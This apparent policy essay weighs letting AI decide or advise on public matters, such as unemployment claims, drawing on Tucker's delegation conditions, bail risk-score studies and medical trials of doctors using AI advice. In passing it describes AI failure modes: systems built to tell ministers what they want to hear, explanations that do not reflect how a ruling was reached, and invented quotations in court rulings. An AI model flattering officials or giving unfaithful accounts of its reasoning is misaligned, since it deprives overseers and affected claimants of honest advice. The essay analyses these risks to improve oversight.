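In his Regulatory Review essay *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker says he thinks expertise is necessary but not sufficient to justify giving unelected officials power. He points out that a government could have an expert body publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. The same is true of AI, so the case for letting it decide needs a benefit that advice can't provide. For expert agencies, Tucker thinks the main such benefit is a credible commitment to a widely shared goal.

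Governments have trouble keeping many kinds of promise. If that were enough reason to delegate, experts would run most of government, so Tucker adds limits. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions for insulating an agency from day-to-day politics. He wants a country to apply them only after wide public debate. The table extends them to an AI that rules on unemployment claims in its own name, a case he did not have in mind.

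| Tucker's condition | An AI that rules on unemployment claims |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Partly met: the law defines who qualifies, but seldom how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to stop one wrongful payment |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Doubtful: parties disagree about how strict the system should be |
| The government has trouble committing to a settled policy | Weak: existing law already limits political interference in single claims |
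| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Could be met: reviewers can run the system on old appeals |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Met for a clear rule, but not if the AI sets how strictly to read an unclear one |
| Legislators can oversee the agency and, separately, the policy | Could be met if the agency publishes its error rates |
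| Society can give decision-makers esteem that ties them to the goal | Not met: the AI has no standing to protect, although its vendor does |

Few human agencies would pass every test. *Money and Banking* judges that even the US Federal Reserve falls short in its work on financial stability, for which Congress set no measurable target.

Routine claims also fare worse in the table than they should, because Tucker wrote the conditions for agencies that make policy. He accepts that fairness can justify shielding people who judge individual cases, but says it cannot justify a power to write rules. An unemployment referee judges individual cases, and so would an AI in her place. But if an ambiguity in the statute came up in thousands of claims and the AI resolved it the same way each time, it would in effect have written a rule in social security, one of the areas where Tucker says elected politicians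 should make the big choices.

Tucker also asks for a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, so that no single politician can appoint a group of allies. Disagreement among members informs the public and stops any one of them from substituting a private goal for the legislature's. He criticises the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for giving a single head too much power and vague objectives. Putting an AI in sole charge of an office would have the same fault.

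### Public acceptance and convenient experts

In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 38 countries, a median of 49% said it would be good for experts, instead of elected officials, to make decisions according to what they thought best for the country. A median of 78% said representative democracy would be good. The political scientists Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella found that Europeans with less trust in their political institutions were more likely to favour expert decision-making. Some of the support for experts may therefore come from disappointment with politicians, and an AI could attract the same support without having earned it.

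Such support may not survive a serious failure. Tucker argues that voters can vote out a government they dislike and keep their faith in the system, but they cannot vote out a central banker, so repeated failures by unelected officials reduce trust in government itself. Daval and colleagues note that polls since the Covid-19 pandemic have found falling trust in the FDA.

Politicians have their own reasons to hand decisions to experts. Tucker observes that the US Congress has strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, knowing that officials will have to set them instead. Congress has told the Environmental Protection Agency to limit air pollution with an "adequate margin of safety". The agency must turn that phrase into a number, which legislators can then criticize as too strict or too lax without having chosen one themselves. In laboratory experiments, people who delegate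 an unpopular choice are blamed less for it.

Officials who formally make a decision can get the same cover from their advisers. Early in the pandemic, British ministers said they were following the science while the minutes of their scientific advisers' meetings were secret. The government later began publishing the minutes, and in October 2020 the public learned from them that three weeks earlier the advisers had included a short lockdown among measures for immediate consideration. Ministers had chosen milder measures, and they could no longer present their policy as simply the scientists' choice. If an AI's recommendation were secret, it would be just as hard to contradict a minister who said "the AI recommended it."

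The FDA gains something similar from its panels. It cites supportive votes in its public statements, but it has usually not reconvened a panel before approving a drug that the panel had opposed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this as a way to manage reputational risk and avoid outside scrutiny. The voting data fit both this explanation and a more innocent one, which is that new trial results had settled the matter and another meeting would have taken months.

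### What courts check

Courts rarely redo the work of expert agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that US law instead makes agencies keep records and give reasons, which lets judges who are not scientists supervise scientists. The drawback is that judges often ask whether a decision is plausible instead of whether it is correct.

From 1984 federal courts also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after the case that established it. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and judges must now interpret statutes for themselves. They still defer to agencies on many technical questions, such as how thoroughly an agency must study environmental effects.

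When a federal official adopts an AI's advice, a court therefore owes no deference to the AI's misreading of a statute. But if the AI misjudges the evidence, the court still gives the finding the respect it gives an agency's view of the facts, because the official signed it. State courts follow their own rules, but a Nevada court reviews a referee's ruling in much the same way.

Records have also been useful to judges partly because they took effort to compile. Caputo describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine soot, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation for changing one number. An AI could write 200 pages of reasons for either outcome in an afternoon, so a thorough record would be weaker evidence that anyone had thought the decision through. Caputo therefore wants the record to cover the AI system as well as the decision. Tucker wants courts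 to review an agency more closely when basic rights are at stake or when its powers fail his conditions. Based on the table above, an AI with its own office would often qualify for this closer review.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Human experts can be questioned under oath. Legislators summon central bankers, and drug companies face their FDA panel in public. An AI can't be deterred by a perjury charge, and its explanation of a ruling may be plausible but have little to do with how it reached the ruling. But an examiner can give the Nevada system the same file a hundred times, changing the claimant's name or one date, and see whether the ruling changes. This test works better on an AI than on a human expert, who would remember the earlier versions. The vendor's engineers can also testify under oath about how they trained the system and which faults they knew of. An agency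 would have to secure access to both the system and the engineers in its contract, or it would be left with what Tucker, writing about bank supervision, calls a "trust us" regime.

Advisers have little protection from dismissal. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) reports that the US health department had 268 advisory committees, and that by July 2025 the government had terminated 79 and left 23 inactive. Officials who make decisions may need more protection, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court distinguished between two kinds of them. It ruled that the president may remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, but that he had not given Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, a proper chance to answer the accusations against her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). *Trump v. Cook* (2026) reasons that if governors could lose their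 jobs over any alleged misstep, knowing this would affect every vote they cast.

An agency can drop an AI without cause or notice. A vendor that hopes to renew its contract therefore has reason to build a system that ministers find agreeable, even though the AI itself will not vote differently out of fear. Tucker quotes Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, who said after a row with Churchill in 1944 that he would be useless from the day he pretended to agree. An agency can test an AI for false agreement by telling it which answer the minister prefers and checking whether its advice changes. If an AI decides in its own name, easy replacement threatens its independence, because a government that dislikes its rulings can quietly install another model. A statute would have to name the version in office and require a public procedure for changing it.

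The lack of rival schools of thought among AI advisers is the hardest to remedy. An FDA panel typically has about 15 members, and a vote of six to three shows the public that the experts are divided. Even a split vote may hide members' doubts. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* reports a search of 14 years of transcripts for members who struggled to choose between yes and no. Fifteen copies of one AI model could not replace such a panel, because they would share the same blind spots. An agency could consult models from several developers and publish their disagreements. But developers train on much of the same text, so agreement among their models would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

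Policy can also change without a vote when officials adopt a different school of expert thought. Tucker's example is US competition law, where judges moved from the Harvard School's suspicion of concentrated markets to the Chicago School's greater tolerance of them, although elected legislators had not chosen the new policy. That shift took years and lawyers argued over it in open court, but a vendor's update could change how an AI assesses every unemployment claim in a state overnight. Caputo proposes that if updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, the agency must follow the procedure for amending a rule.

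## Choosing what the AI hands over: evidence from bail courts

An agency that has AI advise through a human official must choose whether the AI gives that official a risk score, a recommendation or a finished draft. US bail courts offer good evidence on scores and recommendations, because judges there have used both for years and researchers have compared decisions made with and without them.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and on what conditions. A common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must pay before leaving jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man couldn't pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The legal purpose of bail is to bring defendants back to court and protect the public, so the judge has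 to predict, often within minutes, what each one would do if released.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool that helps judges make this prediction. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development, and dozens of US jurisdictions use it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, explains the calculation in *How the PSA Works*:

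1. Court staff record nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony or violent convictions, any missed court dates in the past two years, any older ones, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.
2. The tool gives these facts fixed numbers of points. Four factors count towards the risk of missing court, seven towards the risk of a new arrest and five towards the risk of an arrest for violence.
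3. It converts the points for missing court and for a new arrest into two scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. The points for violence become a flag that is either on or off.
4. A local table turns the scores into a recommendation.

Anyone with the defendant's record can check the arithmetic. That was not true of COMPAS, a commercial tool with hundreds of inputs. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged its secrecy in court.

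The scoring rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own table. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* stresses that the PSA produces no recommendation on its own. The guide advises each jurisdiction to have judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others agree on what should normally happen for each pair of scores. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for example, assigns risk level 1 to a defendant who scores 1 on both scales and level 5 to one who scores 6 on both. A violence flag adds a level.

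Local officials also have to decide what to do when the scores leave out something important. Someone with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge may score very low, so many places tell judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases. The table therefore depends on officials' judgement about how much risk the community will accept, which can't be derived from the scores.

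### What Kentucky changed in 2011

Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changes decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

Kentucky used its own checklist of 12 questions, not the PSA. A pending case added seven points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points. From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The scoring formula stayed the same, and a judge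 could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the share for high-risk defendants, whose treatment barely changed.

This figure may overstate the effect, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. Their predicted risk was almost identical, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for those below the line. Those defendants were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because of the "high risk" label and differences in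 criminal records, which leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

To estimate how often judges had ignored the risk level before the law, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label had about 80% as much effect before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 40% over the 16% rate just above the high-risk line.

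Judges also became more lenient when the risk level could add nothing to what they already knew. Among people facing misdemeanour charges who had none of the checklist's risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

The study has less than three months of data from before the law, so its estimates for that period are rough. Bail became more lenient, but in an earlier study of the same law, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in the number of defendants released, and much of the change in judges' behaviour wore off over time.

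The cut-off was a political choice. About 90% of defendants fell into the low or moderate groups, although judges had been releasing only about a third of them without money bail. With the same risk scores, the legislature could have matched what judges were already doing by recommending leniency only below 4 points instead of below 14.

### Who takes the blame for a release

A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright attributes the Kentucky result to judges facing less blame for the visible mistake when they can point out that the state recommended release.

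In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail when

*pm* < *dk*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, *m* the blame the judge would then face, *d* the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *k* the cost to the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose *p* is 20% and *m* is 100, so the judge's expected loss from release is 20. If *d* is 50% and *k* is 30, the expected loss from money bail is only 15, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation then lowers *m* to 60 by moving some of the blame to the legislature, the expected loss from release falls to 12 and release becomes the better choice, even though the judge's prediction about the defendant hasn't changed.

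This model explains why judges who already knew the risk level still changed their decisions, though other explanations are possible. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's view, or some may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving a reason. Albright does not directly measure how much blame judges expected, but some anecdotes support the liability account. In one, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

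For an agency, the source of the recommendation matters as much as its content. In Kentucky, some of the blame moved to legislators, whom voters could remove. If a vendor had chosen the cut-off, the same recommendation could have made judges feel just as safe, with nobody in public office accountable for the policy. That would be accountability laundering, even if it improved bail decisions.

### Two randomised trials of the PSA

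In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the PSA to court commissioners, who act as judges at first hearings, in a random half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In both trials the judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so neither can separate their effects, unlike the Kentucky study.

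The PSA and its local table recommended release without cash bail in about 65% of cases in each place. The percentages below come from the case counts and shares in the two papers.

| Share released without cash bail | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| When the tool did not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
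| All cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than the tool, which mainly changed who had to pay bail and hardly changed the overall rate. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. It increased release there, but the judges still rejected 72% of the release recommendations they saw.

The trials also show why an agency should not judge an adviser's influence by how often officials agree with it. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the commissioner had seen it, but they would have matched in about 69.9% anyway, the rate when the commissioner had not seen it. The FDA's record of following its panels has no comparison group of decisions made without seeing the panel's advice. A benefits agency could get one by having its AI assess a random sample of claims and hiding the results from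 the officials who decide them.

Seeing the PSA did not make Dane County's decisions significantly more accurate. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, in which 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested again before their cases ended. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

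Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well, since defendants with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay, so even perfect predictions could have improved few outcomes.

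Imai and colleagues turn this into a general criticism of risk scores. A high score means a person is likely to be arrested again if released without bail, but bail helps only if it would prevent that arrest. Some people would be arrested either way, and for others bail could make things worse. An agency could make the same mistake by using a fraud score to choose which claimants to interview. The score might identify claims that are likely to be wrong without showing whether an interview would reveal the error.

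Whether the Utah judges did better with the tool depends on which outcomes count as harms. Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing judges the tool generally grows stronger the more harm one attributes to cash bail, because judges who saw it released more people.

### Judges who override the tool

RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the small effect of risk assessment tools on bail and detention to judges frequently ignoring the advice. That describes Utah well. But ignoring the advice does harm only if the judge's own view is worse than the advice, which is difficult to establish for defendants who stay in jail.

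Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed the problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned cases to judges almost at random. Because the judges saw similar defendants, the behavior of people released by lenient judges can be used to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The study then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges are penalized for releasing the wrong people but not for preferring to release more.

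On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after someone else on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The groups did not differ in experience,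 but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the commissioner. The cities, tools and tests all differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold the release rate constant, so they counted every recommendation of cash bail for someone who would have behaved well as an error by the tool. Dane County's table recommended cash bail for over a third of defendants, although only about 5% of cases led to a new violent arrest. Much of the tool's poor performance could therefore come from the strict table rather than the scores. An agency that tests only the final recommendation may discard a useful prediction because somebody set the cut-off badly.

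Public scrutiny changes how judges use recommendations, but not necessarily for the better. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so the judges do not appear to have used the advice more effectively. Their behaviour fits Albright's account of blame, since judges would face the most blame during a campaign if someone they released against the tool's advice committed a crime.

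### When the adviser is a language model

These bail tools only add up points from a checklist, so evidence about officials who use them may understate both the benefits of a language model's advice and its influence on their decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 the facts used by the PSA in the Dane County cases and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher and less accurate than the human decision-maker. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and had only a few facts about each defendant, while the commissioner had held a hearing. The result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full record.

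A current model could also use some of the information that gave the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study their advantage. For example, unlike the PSA, it can take into account a mental health crisis described in a police report. The official's remaining advantage would come from information outside the file, such as how a defendant answers a question. Utah's judges held no hearing, so they would have had little to add.

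Most of the public evidence on judges' own use of language models comes from experiments and mistakes. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had responded to whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, but not to precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent instead. Some people would prefer the model's approach, but a judge who routinely signed such a model's drafts would adopt that approach without having chosen it.

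Also in 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told the US Senate that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other had used Perplexity, and that their offices had released the drafts without the usual checks. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors after the rulings came out. Many people who appeal a benefit decision have no lawyer to spot such errors.

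### Choosing between a score, a recommendation and a draft

A risk score makes most sense when the law lets the official make a real trade-off, because it provides a prediction and leaves the official to decide how cautious to be. But a score can influence that decision, especially if it comes with a label. In Kentucky, defendants just on the "low" side of the line between low and moderate risk were 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just on the "moderate" side, although the state made the same recommendation for both. An agency can reduce this effect by reporting local outcomes for each score, such as how many of every 100 people with that score missed court. In Dane County, this would have shown commissioners that a 6 was not much more alarming than a 3.

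A recommendation is more useful when an agency wants officials to treat similar cases alike, or wants to change what they normally do. Somebody with the authority to make policy should then set the cut-off and publish it. With a language model, the cut-off may be hard to find, because a recommendation to refuse a claim already depends on a judgment about how much doubt is too much. The agency would have to write that standard into the model's instructions and test whether the model follows it.

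Kentucky's law also suggests having the AI recommend only one of the possible outcomes. An unemployment agency notices its wrong payments more easily than its wrong refusals, so its AI could recommend approval when the evidence supports a claim and otherwise make no recommendation. Officials could then point to the recommendation if they were criticised for granting a claim, but would have to find their own reasons for refusing one. In Kentucky, judges did not become noticeably harsher towards the defendants who received no recommendation. Benefits officials might still treat the lack of a recommendation as advice to refuse, so the agency would need to watch for a rise in refusals among those claims.

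A finished draft saves the most time, particularly where the law requires written reasons, but disagreeing with it also takes the most effort. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation with two words on the telephone. If a recommendation that easy to reject still changed decisions, a draft will probably change more of them, although the bail studies did not test this.

The AI could make disagreement easier by writing two drafts, one granting the claim and one refusing it, each with references to the evidence. Rejecting either outcome would then take the referee the same amount of writing time. But a capable AI can make the wrong outcome sound convincing, so the referee would need enough time to check the evidence behind both.

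An agency can also vary the form of advice by type of case. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing the PSA would have improved decisions slightly, and only for defendants with high scores and a violence flag. In Nevada, the AI could write a full draft when a claim depends on whether the claimant earned enough to qualify, since the referee can check that against payslips. When the dispute is about whether the claimant had good cause to leave her job, and the referee has heard both her and her employer, the AI could list the relevant evidence and law without recommending a decision.

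## Deciding how far the official may depart from the advice: evidence from medicine

Once an agency has chosen what its AI hands over, it must decide how freely the official may override the advice. An official who can never override it is only signing off on the AI's decisions, but overriding it too readily loses much of the AI's accuracy. Medicine offers the best evidence on where to set the limit, because researchers can give doctors cases with a known diagnosis and count how often AI advice leads them towards or away from it. Researchers studying bail could rarely check decisions this way for defendants who stayed in jail.

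### When a human with the last word helps

A doctor who decides after seeing an AI's advice improves on the AI when she rejects wrong advice, and does harm when she rejects right advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combine the two effects in a formula for how often the final decision is right:

*pH·pAI* + *pH*(1 − *pAI*)(1 − *FAR*) + (1 − *pH*)*pAI·HR*

Here *pH* is the chance that the doctor is right on her own, and *pAI* is the chance that the AI is right. The hit rate, *HR*, is the chance that she follows correct advice when her first answer was wrong. The false alarm rate, *FAR*, is the chance that she follows wrong advice when her first answer was right. The formula assumes that she never abandons an answer the AI agrees with, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong about the patients she gets wrong.

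Suppose the doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, takes right advice 95% of the time and takes wrong advice half the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.675 + 0.0375 + 0.21375, or 92.6%, which is better than either alone. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the two together are right 98.1% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

| In 10,000 cases | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
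|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 375 | 38 |
| Errors she adds by refusing right advice | 113 | 124 |
| Final accuracy | 92.6% | 98.1% |

The doctor is as skilled as before, but the better AI makes fewer errors for her to catch and gives slightly more correct advice for her to refuse. Her refusals do as much harm as good when the AI is right about 96.8% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, she has to be more selective about overruling it to be of any use. With the 99% AI, she would need to accept at least 98.5% of the correct advice that contradicts her. If she accepted everything, the pair would be exactly as accurate as the AI, and she would never use her power to overrule it.

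### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally. With the 99% AI, the doctor adds about 3.3 errors for each one she corrects, so she does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are more than 3.3 times as serious as those she adds. This could happen if she mostly caught missed cancers and mostly added unnecessary scans. In unemployment claims, a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while the state can sometimes recover a wrong payment. An agency that weighs the errors this way could let a referee overrule the AI on her own to grant a claim, but require a colleague's agreement before she overrules it to refuse one.

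The formula also works only where decisions can be marked right or wrong. A patient may reasonably prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, and a doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation for that reason has made no mistake. Whether caring for a sick parent is good cause to leave a job is also partly a value judgement. If an agency tests its AI on old appeals, the AI's score on such claims mainly measures how often it agrees with earlier referees. A high score is therefore a weak reason to restrict the present referee's freedom to depart from the AI's advice.

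An AI can also have high average accuracy but do poorly on cases unlike its training data. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a review in which most image-reading systems lost some accuracy on data from outside their original setting. It also describes fracture detectors, trained on patients of mixed ages, that can fail on children's wrists because growing bones look different. Its examples are mostly narrow image classifiers, and a general-purpose model may handle unusual cases better. But an AI that assesses benefits claims could still be right 99% of the time overall and only 60% of the time on claims under a new statute.

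On those claims, the doctor in the example would reach 74.3% with the AI's advice, far better than the AI alone but slightly worse than the 75% she would reach without it. The agency would do best to withhold the advice until it had tested the AI on the new rules. Toma and Yusupov suggest a second program that flags patients who differ from the training population. An agency could also use such a program to show officials when to rely on their own judgement.

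### Results from before 2025

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

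| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers were misled less often, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The study probably exaggerates the danger in a real clinic, because its pretend AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

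An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A benefits official may similarly stop looking for problems the AI has not flagged, so a record of overrides would not show all the AI's influence.

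Some of this deference is mostly not specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally in both cases. Replacing the AI with a trusted human adviser might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The other influential result suggested the opposite fault, that doctors make too little use of good advice. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using the usual reference tools, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first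 impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

### How doctors have done with AI since then

In most later trials, doctors did better with a language model than without one. The clearest example is *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). In it, 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, made 556 assessments of complex written cases and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time. The figure rose to 57.5% for doctors who gave their own answer and could then revise it after seeing GPT-5's suggestions, but it was 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

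Most of that gap came from doctors rejecting correct advice. In 178 assessments, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched in 85 of them, a hit rate of 48%. Wrong advice led doctors to abandon one of 69 initially correct answers. The false alarm rate is probably higher than one in 69, because the 69 seem to include answers that the AI agreed with, but these doctors were clearly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

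*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer of an AI that cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their hit rate was 64.3% and their false alarm rate 35.4%. By the formula, doctors with those rates improve on an AI only if it is right less than about 81% of the time. By the paper's counts, this AI was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so accuracy was about five percentage points lower with the doctors deciding than it would have been if the AI's answers had simply been followed.

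Assuming independent errors overstates how well the doctors can catch the AI's mistakes. In the same counts, they answered 71% of all the questions correctly at first, but only 52% of those that the AI got wrong. An official who finds the same cases hard as the AI does will also catch fewer of its errors than the formula predicts.

| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
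|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

Each trial used its own cases and scoring, so figures can be compared only within a row. The pattern also fits the Los Angeles caseworkers, whose results with almost perfect suggestions imply a hit rate of roughly 53%.

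People who know least about a subject may benefit most from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 doctors diagnose rare blood diseases before and after seeing the output of OpenAI's o1 model. Less experienced doctors improved and specialists did not. When the model missed the diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve or got worse.

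### When the advice is wrong

We can learn little from an average gain about the cases where an official's scrutiny is most needed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested this directly. According to Sánchez, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. One group could choose to consult ordinary advice from a language model. The other group's model gave advice with serious deliberate errors in three of six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with errors scored 14 percentage points lower.

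The course did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the course helped. Training of this kind may still help doctors benefit from good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors with AI training. Bentegeac and colleagues quote its result as 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without.

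Agencies often hope that an explanation will help officials spot wrong advice, but whether it does seems to depend on its form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis with reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The gains from the diagnosis by itself (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

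Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list, though that might seem the most cautious format because it shows several possibilities. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when shown a wrong diagnosis alone and 30% when shown one with step-by-step reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the headline figure suggests, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning. Among cases in which the model did equally well in every format, the benefit was no longer significant.

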